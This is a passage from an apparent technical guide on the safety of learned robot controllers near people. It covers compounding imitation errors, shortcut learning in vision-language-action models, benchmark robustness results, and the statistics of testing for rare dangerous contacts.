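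Doubling the length of the task from 500 to 1,000 decisions more than triples the average number of bad steps, from 107 to about 368. To keep the chance of any mistake in a 500-decision rollout below 1%, the arm would have to make no more than about one mistake in 50,000 decisions.

### Letting the robot make its own mistakes

If the trouble is that the recordings contain only the demonstrator's situations, an obvious remedy is to record the robot's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), under the name DAgger. It works in rounds:

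1. The robot attempts the task under a mixture of the demonstrator's control and the network's.
2. The demonstrator states what she would have done in each situation that came up.
3. Developers add these answers to all the data from earlier rounds and train a new network on the whole collection.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes a method that trains each new network on every trajectory so far, and points out that most reinforcement learning fits only the latest data. The method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

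Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches, so that it makes $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. If each mistake leads to at most $u$ more bad steps than the right action would have, assuming the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards, the mistakes add at most $uT\varepsilon$ bad steps on average. For the sorting arm, with $u = 10$, that is 5 bad steps instead of 107.

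Looser forms of DAgger are still in use. People supplied this kind of data when they stepped in to correct the robot in Amin and colleagues' work. DAgger is harder to apply to safety because it teaches a robot to recover from mistakes, and a blow to someone's hand can't be undone. It could still supply the near misses that ordinary demonstrations lack, but collecting them would mean letting a half-trained network partly control the robot close to somebody's hand.

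A safety filter can also put the robot in situations missing from its training data (see "What does overriding a learned controller do to its behaviour?").

### Is the bound too pessimistic?

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound describes a worst case, and later theory has moved it in both directions.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that plain imitation can do much better. A longer demonstration contains more labelled decisions, so with the same number of demonstrations $\varepsilon$ can shrink as $T$ grows, which cancels one factor of $T$. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that the extra cost need only grow in proportion to $T$. If the total cost of a rollout has a fixed upper limit, the extra cost need not depend on $T$.

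Their result applies to the usual training objective for imitation learning, but only if the network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour. At the sorting table this is doubtful. The demonstrator may slow down because she hears a chair scrape, and a network with only camera images can't reproduce that rule however long it trains. The theory also assumes that the robot works in the same range of situations as the demonstrator, so it gives no assurance about a new table.

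Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. The older analysis counts actions as right or wrong. A robot's actions are joint angles and speeds, which are always slightly off. The question is then whether the deviations shrink or grow. Suppose that the arm is 0.1 mm off at the start. If the deviation grows by 2% at each decision, it exceeds the width of the table within one rollout:

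$$0.1\ \text{mm} \times 1.02^{500} \approx 2\ \text{m}$$

If it shrinks by 2% each time and each decision adds a new error of 0.1 mm, it never exceeds 5 mm.

An imitator's errors can grow even in a machine where disturbances naturally die out. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for some control problems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Where the imitator has no data, its own corrections can amplify a disturbance that the machine would otherwise have absorbed.

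More spread-out demonstrations can avoid this failure, and so can a less simple controller, such as one that outputs action chunks or samples its actions at random. Popular robot controllers already do both, and Simchowitz and colleagues offer their theory as a partial explanation of why this works.

Chunks help because they reduce the number of times an error can feed into the next decision. With half-second chunks, a 50-second task has 100 decisions instead of 500. But chunks also make the robot slower to react to a hand in the arm's path.

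### Where shortcuts come from

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace many shortcuts to the way in which researchers assemble large robot datasets. Some factors should determine the robot's action, such as the instruction and the positions of the objects. Others, such as the camera's position and the background, shouldn't. Call the first group $u$ and the second $v$. A network can learn a shortcut when the two are not independent in the training data:

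$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot recordings, combines many datasets that different teams recorded. Each team had its own room, camera position and set of tasks. A recording's camera position therefore identifies its dataset, which narrows down the likely tasks.

For two datasets with no tasks or camera positions in common, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of the connection on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other):

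$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

$C$ is the amount of variety within the two datasets, measured in bits. Suppose the sorting arm's developers record red blocks from the left on Monday and blue blocks from the right on Tuesday. Neither day has any variety, so $C = 0$ and the connection is perfect. If each day instead has four tasks and four camera positions, mixed freely and none shared with the other day, $C = 8$ and the connection falls to 0.33. Adding more variety weakens the connection further but never removes it, although overlap between the days can, for instance if both cover the same tasks from the same positions.

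Xing and colleagues then produced the fault on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on recordings of one instruction from one viewpoint and a second instruction from another. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. The success rate on such new combinations was 0.2. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised it to 0.75 and eliminated the shortcut behaviour. Adding synthetic images that showed each recording from the other viewpoint instead raised the success rate to 0.55.

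It is encouraging that a small amount of well-chosen data fixed the problem, but variety in the wrong place made things worse. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own viewpoint, and a small VLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero. A developer who reports "ten camera positions" has therefore shown very little until somebody checks which tasks go with which positions. For the sorting arm, somebody would need to check whether hands appear with every kind of bin, block and lighting.

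The experiment with the real arm was small, and people judged by eye how far the robot was following a shortcut. Xing and colleagues can show that the conditions for shortcuts are present in a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, which is useful for a developer, but they acknowledge that they can't say which specific shortcuts a network has learned from it.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason why VLAs often ignore their instructions. A recording pairs many images and actions with a single instruction, as with the sorting arm, where 500 images share one. If the scene already makes clear which task is under way, the network can predict the actions from the images alone, so training does little to make it use the instruction.

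### What happens when the objects move

The best evidence about these faults comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that researchers widely use to compare VLAs. The usual test gives a model 50 attempts at each of 40 tasks, and leading models succeed in well over 90% of attempts.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests barely differ from the training data. The instruction, objects, room and goal are the same, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. LIBERO lets the robot act for itself, so it would reveal compounding error that arises in familiar scenes, but it can't reveal shortcuts that work in both the training and test scenes.

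Zhou and colleagues altered a task in which the robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still went to the usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot carried out nearly the same motion as before.

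They then tested three models on systematic versions of these changes. OpenVLA and π0 had success rates of zero when objects swapped places or when the goal changed to a different task in the same scene. π0.5 did better on the swaps, with 38% in one group of tasks, but was close to zero on the changed goals. All three mostly kept their high scores when the original motion was still correct, for instance when the instruction was only reworded.

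Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. Some of their success rates, in percent:

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Objects added or moved | New background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 67.7 |
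| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 80.0 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable for the camera because they moved it up to twice as far away and, in some tests, a long way round the scene. A developer can also prevent camera movement by bolting the camera down. Changes to the starting pose are more worrying, because a robot that has drifted off course is by definition in an unfamiliar pose. π0's fall from 94.2% to 6.6% suggests that it would have had great difficulty recovering from its own mistakes, and the figure of 107 bad steps is based on that assumption.

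The models did use their cameras, since success fell to almost nothing when all images were blacked out. With only the wrist camera, three models still had success rates between 43% and 67%. But on one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When asked for a different object in the same scene, the robot tended to fetch the original one, and success dropped almost to zero.

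Combined changes reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. If a model succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time with either of two changes, independent effects would give 40% with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each combination, and consistently found lower success rates than this kind of calculation predicts. A developer who has tested the sorting arm separately with gloves and dim light therefore can't multiply the results to predict how it will do with both.

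### Have newer models fixed this?

Partly. Some of the published scores also overstate the problem, because of the way in which researchers ran the benchmark.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, explain the flaw in an appendix. LIBERO-PRO's changed-goal test writes a new instruction into the task file, but the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. A robot tested this way receives the old instruction but is scored on the new goal. An independent re-evaluation of π0.5 with the correct instruction gave a success rate of 0.26, not the published 0.01. The 0.26 figure comes from a discussion thread, not a peer-reviewed paper, and Singh and Kanjilal did not re-run the evaluation. They also couldn't establish which instruction the other published scores were based on, so the zeros for OpenVLA and π0 on changed goals are uncertain too.

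The flaw doesn't affect the test in which objects swap places, because the instruction is unchanged. On that test, π0.5 scored 0.27 in the re-evaluation, close to the published average of 0.21.

Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 themselves on an easier test, in which only the target object moves, and compared it with RageVLA, their own much smaller model. The two figures in each cell are for movement along the tabletop's two axes.

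| Target moved by | π0.5 success | RageVLA success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91%, 92% | 98%, 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5%, 61% | 88%, 94% |
| 21 cm | 39.5%, 18.5% | 90.5%, 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5%, 7% | 86.5%, 49.5% |

π0.5 failed every episode at 35 cm, but half of those episodes were impossible because the object was out of reach, the basket had been moved off the table, or the task file wouldn't load.

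The table is evidence against the claim that these models merely replay memorised motions. A gripper on a fixed path would presumably miss an object 14 cm away every time, but π0.5 picked it up in about 60% of attempts. Its motion evidently depends on both the object's current position and its original one. π0.5 also degrades much more gradually than OpenVLA and π0, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, fail completely once the object has moved more than 14 cm.

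RageVLA's training data break the connection between objects and places. Singh and Kanjilal cut human demonstrations into segments, such as the approach and the grasp, and attached each segment to the object it acts on. They then scattered the objects and furniture over the table and moved each segment along with its object. They kept the trajectories that still succeeded in simulation and used 132,610 of them for training. The model also receives a list of detected objects and their positions. It scored 0.72 overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for π0.5.

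To check whether the list mattered, they shuffled the positions in it and left the camera images unchanged. The success rate in the original scenes fell from 0.965 to 0.215. This is good evidence that the model acts on the positions it receives, because a memorised motion would still have worked in those scenes.

The result warrants some caution. Both authors work for the company behind the model, and they trained it with only one random seed and tested it only in simulation. They also don't separate the effects of the varied data and the object list. On changed goals, RageVLA leads π0.5 by 0.52 to 0.26 if the re-evaluation is right, but it is slightly behind in two of the four groups of tasks. It also does worse than π0.5 when objects look different, the one factor the new data didn't vary.

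Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model on over 20,000 varied trajectories. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot began in a new starting pose. Varied data seem to reduce a model's dependence on the conditions that the developer varied effectively, but to help much less with other conditions.

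More recent models also cope better with changed starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model from October 2026, fine-tuned only on the standard demonstrations, succeeds 96.2% of the time with changed starting poses. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus overall is 87.8%, 2.1 percentage points above π0.5. This is a large improvement on π0, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to the best current systems. But the changes still raise the model's failure rate nearly sevenfold, from 1.8% on the original tasks to 12.2% on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a sixfold rise for another recent model, from 3.25% to about 20%.

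In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general reasoning model that can interpret images, using trial and error in simulation instead of demonstrations. In November 2026 they reported scores of 57.4% on changed goals and 57.5% on swapped objects, compared with 74.4% on the original tasks. Averaged over four kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO, their model scored 62.1% and π0.5 scored 53.3%. That comparison uses the disputed figure for π0.5. Using 0.26 instead raises π0.5's average to about 60%, which removes most of the overall lead, although the new model still scores more than twice as high on changed goals. The same correction would nearly eliminate the lead that Xu and colleagues report for their training method, which averages 27% on swaps and changed goals against 11% for π0.5.

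Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating motions. Training by trial and error may also help, because the robot learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to, as with DAgger. However, the model is less accurate than π0.5 on familiar tasks and far slower. A round of reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds on very fast hardware, and occasionally more than half a minute, which would be much too slow to react to a person's hand. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so training did not reward the model for avoiding people.

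### Training against the worst case

Another idea is to search for the inputs on which the network does worst and train on those. This is adversarial training. In its usual form, each training image is replaced by the most damaging variation within a small distance of it:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x_i\|<\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the network's output is, and $\delta$ is the size of the permitted change. The aim is a network that does not fail unexpectedly on inputs close to its training data.

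Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tried this on a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognised the gestures that switch following on and off, and another turned laser distance measurements into driving commands. For the driving network, they extended the method to a realistic safety rule that the robot must not drive forward when something is within 20 cm in front of it. Their training procedure could certify that the network obeyed the rule for every input in a defined set, and they tried three increasingly strict versions.

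| Training of the driving network | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Rule, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Rule, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Rule, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network with standard training passed every scenario, yet the researchers could construct laser readings that made it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The certified networks were immune to this but failed at ordinary driving. At the two milder levels, all the failures happened while the robot was driving forwards, near the edge of the region the rule covered.

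The gesture network showed a similar decline. With standard training, it switched the robot on or off by mistake twice in seven scenarios. Adversarial training against barely perceptible changes to the images made no difference when the changes were the smaller of two sizes, but raised the number of mistakes to 18 at the larger size. A robot that starts moving without a command is a hazard, so the decline affects safety as well as usefulness.

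The earlier paper covered only seven scenarios with one robot and fairly small training sets, which is thin evidence for such a sweeping title. Lechner, Amini, Rus and Henzinger tested newer training methods and added an autonomous driving task in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022). The newer methods helped somewhat, but the loss in ordinary accuracy still far outweighed the gain in robustness. These results come from much smaller networks than today's VLAs and may not apply to them. Still, they give developers a reason to consider enforcing a rule such as "stop within 20 cm" outside the network, where it doesn't compete with everything else the network has to learn (see "How can a learned controller be held inside those limits?").

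### A hand in the remembered place

None of the LIBERO benchmarks contains a person, so their meaning for people is a matter of inference.

At the sorting table, the person reaches for the same blocks as the arm, so her hand is most likely to be where blocks usually stand. If she picks up the block that the arm was about to take, her fingers are where the block was. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, robots went to the usual place and closed the gripper whether the right object, the wrong object or nothing was there. A sorting arm with the same fault would close its gripper on her fingers.

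A robot that doesn't react to unfamiliar objects could add to the danger. Fei and colleagues found that adding such objects to the scene barely reduced the success of several models, and they count this as a strength. It is one when a robot has to fetch a bottle from a crowded table, but a controller that doesn't change its motion when a strange object appears may not change it for a hand, which also had no part in the training task. RageVLA's object detector recognises only LIBERO's own objects and furniture, so it wouldn't list a hand.

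Some systems may do better, because the web images used to train VLAs include many hands and their robot data may include people. π0.5's partial success with displaced objects also shows that memorised places don't fully determine its motion. But a robot that usually adjusts can still close its gripper on somebody's fingers when it doesn't.

A developer could test for this fairly easily by replacing a block with a padded dummy hand during a rollout and counting how often the gripper closes on the hand. The test should include places where blocks stood in most of the training recordings, since a memorised motion would end there.

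## How much testing would show that a learned controller is safe near people?

Suppose the sorting arm's developer runs the dummy-hand test 50 times and the gripper never closes on the hand. An arm that grabs the hand in one run out of 50, on average, would still have a 36% chance of passing all 50 runs.

To see which failure rates a clean record does rule out, let $p$ be the chance of failure in one rollout. If the rollouts are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

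$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Rollouts, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many tests. The probability that this particular arm fails less than 5.8% of the time may be different, because it also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

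If some rollouts fail, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the equivalent bound, which is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance. One failure in 50 rollouts raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide whether a customer should accept a controller whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. It counts an episode as failed if the controller misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. A freeze and a crushed finger would each add one failure to that count, so the sorting arm's developer has to count dangerous contacts separately to bound injuries.

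### From rollouts to hours of work

Dangerous contacts can happen at any time, so it is more natural to count them per hour. After $T$ hours without one, the 95% upper bound on the hourly rate is about $3/T$. Fifty rollouts of 50 seconds each take 42 minutes, so if the arm makes no dangerous contact in any of them, the upper bound is still about 4.3 an hour.

Standards for safety functions, such as an automatic stop, use rates in the region of one dangerous failure in a million hours (see "What evidence do standards and law ask for?"). They don't set this rate for a learned controller as a whole, and it serves here only as a yardstick. To show it by testing, the developer needs

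$$T \approx \frac{3}{10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}} = 3\ \text{million hours}$$

without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years for one robot running day and night. A thousand robots could do it in about four months. A single dangerous failure along the way would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

A limit of one dangerous failure per million hours is not excessively strict. A thousand robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would still average two such failures a year between them.

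### Why testing alone runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour mission had to be one in a billion. Seeing a single failure would take over 1.1 million years of testing on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They concluded that statistics can't establish failure rates below one in ten million hours. They class one in a million hours as only "moderate" reliability, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to robots.

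Their objections to the usual shortcuts do apply to learned controllers. One shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. But frequent faults tend to appear first, so progress slows as only the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose total test time grew nearly 12-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than 4-fold.

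Another shortcut is redundancy, such as having three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate of joint failure could be one in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as high, and that a year of testing would most likely reveal none. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and saw far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure makes another's more likely. For example, two networks that learned to detect hands from the same recordings of bare hands could both miss a gloved hand.

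Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much an observer should believe after a clean test. If she starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees no failure in $t_0$ hours, the chance of a further $t$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the sorting arm has even odds of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. In one version of their calculation, earlier evidence equivalent to $b$ hours of testing is added to the test, so that $t_0$ becomes $b + t_0$. For the observer to give the arm even odds of lasting another million hours after a 1,000-hour test, $b$ must be 999,000, so almost all of her confidence would have to come from evidence other than the test.

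### What can stand in for the missing hours?

One source of prior confidence is the developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its earlier uses, and nobody had a view of it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight safe robots, that is 90% for the ninth. This is useful but well short of near-certainty, and it assumes that the ninth robot resembles the other eight. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software, and a developer who has just changed the network's architecture and training data has even less reason to assume it.

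Some systems also need far fewer hours of testing than the calculation suggests. The arm can hit a hand only when one is within reach, so most of the 3 million hours would test nothing. If the person reaches in every ten minutes, one dangerous failure in a million hours is one in 6 million reaches, and showing that rate would take about 18 million reaches without a dangerous failure. A rig that pushes a dummy hand into the arm's path every ten seconds would need 50,000 hours, and 20 such rigs would finish in three and a half months. Butler and Finelli recognised this possibility for systems that rarely receive an input and are quick to test, but they saw no use for it in flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second.

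A test lasting three and a half months is feasible, but the 18 million reaches would have to vary as people's reaches do, and the rig would have to detect every dangerous contact. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about software tests on cheap, fast computers in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper. When enough tests can be run, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results can be trusted. They add that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, correcting readers who thought they had proposed a fixed number.

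Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that developers who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

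Good design practice and formal proof are weak evidence that a program fails less than once in a million hours, but they can be evidence that it has no dangerous faults at all. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest assigning a separate probability to the program having no such faults, which they consider particularly useful for pairs of dissimilar systems. A network with billions of parameters is unlikely to be free of dangerous faults. This is one reason to add a simple mechanism beside it, such as a short program that stops the arm when a hand comes too close, which is much more likely to be free of them, at least if its sensors work.

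Prior evidence can also be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, starts from the observation that intensive, expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident probabilities often turn out wrong. An assessor should have a good reason for giving such an analysis the weight of 999,000 hours of testing.

### Comparing two controllers takes fewer trials

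Robotics laboratories run much smaller tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) says that manipulation tests usually have 10 to 60 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for dexterous robot hands and found only 70 papers that state the number of trials behind a reported rate. The Toyota Research Institute's study of large behaviour models, which are controllers trained on many tasks at once, used careful statistics and 50 hardware rollouts per task and condition. That is thorough for the field, but 50 rollouts without a failure would still leave the upper bound on the failure rate at 5.8%.

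The purpose of most such tests is to find out which of two controllers is better. Snyder and colleagues propose a sequential test for this, which lets testers look at the result after every pair of rollouts and stop once it is clear. The evidence $X$ starts at 1. After each pair, testers score the old controller's rollout $r_0$ and the new one's $r_1$ between 0 and 1, and update

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big]$$

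where $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one pair counts. They declare the new controller better when $X$ reaches 20. If the new controller is in fact no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With $\xi = 0.5$, each outright win multiplies $X$ by 1.5, so eight wins in a row are enough. The real method adjusts $\xi$ as results come in.

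Partial scores help because they distinguish an arm that does 90% of the job from one that never moves, whereas a success rate counts both as zero. On data from over 4,500 hardware and 2,000 simulated rollouts, the method at best needed 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size and 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure.

This saving does not apply to rare harm. If testers score a rollout 1 when nobody gets hurt and 0 otherwise, and neither controller hurts anyone, then $r_1 - r_0 = 0$ and $X$ stays at 1 however many rollouts they run. Suppose one controller strikes a hand in one rollout out of 100 and another in one out of 1,000. In 50 rollouts of each, there is a 58% chance that neither strikes anybody and the tenfold difference in danger goes undetected.

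### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated rollouts are cheap, but a bound calculated from them alone is a bound for the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run some situations both in reality and in simulation, average the difference, and add it to the simulated average:

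$$\text{estimate} = \text{simulated average} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) over the pairs}$$

If the arm scores 80% in simulation, and the paired real trials score 10 points lower than their simulated copies, the estimated real-world score is 70%. The method then adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of pairs.

The researchers tested this on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They measured how well one controller, which had learned to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, this took over 25% fewer hardware trials than reaching the same width through real trials alone. For a fine-tuned π0, the reduction was over 20%.

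The saving depends on how well simulation predicts individual real outcomes. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes was 0.72 for the tomato controller and 0.59 for π0. When Badithela and colleagues restricted π0 to three easier starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit. Running more simulations doesn't help, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the correction.

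The correction is least reliable for rare harm. Suppose 60 paired trials include no dangerous contact, real or simulated. The average difference is zero, but by the same zero-failure bound as before, the simulator could still miss a dangerous contact in up to 4.9% of situations. A million more simulated rollouts would not lower that figure. The University of York's *Using simulation* asks developers to show that a simulation matches the real world closely enough for its use. For rare contacts with people, showing this would take a great many real reaches, or good independent evidence about how the simulated bodies and sensors behave.

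### Guarantees from the training environments

The bounds so far use fresh trials after training. PAC-Bayes bounds ("probably approximately correct", combined with a Bayesian-style prior) let developers use the same environments to train a controller and to bound its failure rate in new ones. These bounds include a penalty that grows as training moves the controller further from that prior.

Training starts from a probability distribution $P_0$ over controllers, fixed before anyone sees the $N$ training environments, and ends with another distribution $P$. For each attempt, the robot draws a controller from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected failure rate in new environments satisfies

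$$C(P) \;\le\; \hat{C}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

$\hat{C}(P)$ is the failure rate in the training environments, and KL measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. If a network memorises its training environments, $P$ usually has to move far from $P_0$, which makes the bound loose.

Ren, Veer and Majumdar applied this to imitation learning in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020). Demonstrations supply $P_0$, and a second phase of training in new environments adjusts the controller to make the bound as low as possible. They tested the approach on grasping mugs, pushing objects and navigating indoors.

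For example, with 1,000 environments, a KL of 5, 95% confidence and a training failure rate of 3%, the penalty is 7.8 percentage points and the bound on the failure rate is 10.8%. For a controller that never failed in training, a tighter version of the theorem lowers the bound to about 1.2%. A thousand new trials without a failure would give a bound of 0.3%. PAC-Bayes is therefore useful when environments are scarce and a failure rate of a few per cent is acceptable. To show a rate of one in a million, even the tighter version would need about 17 million environments without a failure.

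### Looking for failures on purpose

Random testing spends most of its time on situations where nothing goes wrong. A failure search instead uses earlier results to choose the next test and concentrates on conditions that look difficult.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a two-stage search in simulation. The first stage spreads tests evenly over eight conditions, including friction, weight, object size and the number of obstacles. The second concentrates on the region where the arm succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, to locate the boundary between success and failure. All 30,000 experiments, across two robots, took under 14 hours on one workstation. One arm, running the same hand-written program in both stages, succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 tests in the first and 63.9% of 10,000 in the second. The rate rose because the test conditions changed. In this case they became easier, since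 the arm had failed over most of the original range.

Neither percentage is a failure rate for ordinary work, since no factory draws its objects evenly from Kim's ranges. To convert a search result into a rate, developers have to weight each situation by how often it occurs in use. Suppose a search at the sorting table tries 1,000 gloved reaches in dim light and finds 50 dangerous contacts. If one real reach in 10,000 is of this kind, such reaches contribute

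$$0.05 \times 0.0001 = 5\ \text{dangerous contacts per million reaches}$$

At six reaches an hour, that is 30 such contacts per million hours, or 30 times the yardstick. A thousand well-chosen tests would have shown that the arm isn't good enough, whereas it would take about 200,000 ordinary reaches, on average, to produce one such contact.

A search that finds no dangerous contacts is much less informative. Such contacts may depend on a condition the designer didn't include, such as the ruler. The weights are uncertain too, because somebody has to estimate how often people wear gloves in dim light. A developer can use a search to reject a controller or find out what to fix, but can't count its clean results as hours of normal work.

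### Were the trials independent, and was the table typical?

Every bound above assumes independent trials drawn from the same range of situations, with the same frequencies, as the robot will meet in use.

Repeated trials with the same person may not be independent. Suppose ten people each reach in 100 times and the arm never touches them. If contact depends on chance details of each reach, the 1,000 trials put an upper bound of 0.3% on the contact rate. If it depends on traits of the person, such as skin tone or way of moving, the sample size is ten, and up to 26% of people could be at risk. GS and colleagues avoid this problem in simulation by drawing a new starting state and new noise for each episode. In the test of the tomato controller, Badithela and colleagues averaged the five trials with each object into one score so that repeat trials didn't count as tests of new objects.

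A mismatch between test and use can be a bigger problem. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. The US Department of Defense similarly warns in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that black-box AI components have unknown performance in untested scenarios.

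Let $q$ be the share of working hours spent in situations that the tests never included. The tests place no limit on what happens in those hours. With one dangerous failure per hour as the worst case, the overall rate could be as high as

$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{test}} + q$$

where $p_{\text{test}}$ is the hourly bound from the tests. If a child sits at the table for one hour in 10,000, the bound can't go below one failure in 10,000 hours, whatever happened in the other 9,999. To reach one in a million, the developer would have to keep unfamiliar situations below one hour in a million, or show by other means that the arm is safe in them.

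Kim reports an extreme case of such a mismatch. The same trained version of GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of tests in one simulator and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. All seven VLAs in the comparison scored zero in the second simulator, while a hand-written program scored 100%. The uniform zeros may partly reflect how that simulator presented its images and tasks to the networks. Even so, a narrow confidence interval from the first simulator would have been useless for predicting performance in the second.

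### What happens to the evidence after retraining?

The 3 million hours also have to come from one unchanged controller. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make a program. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

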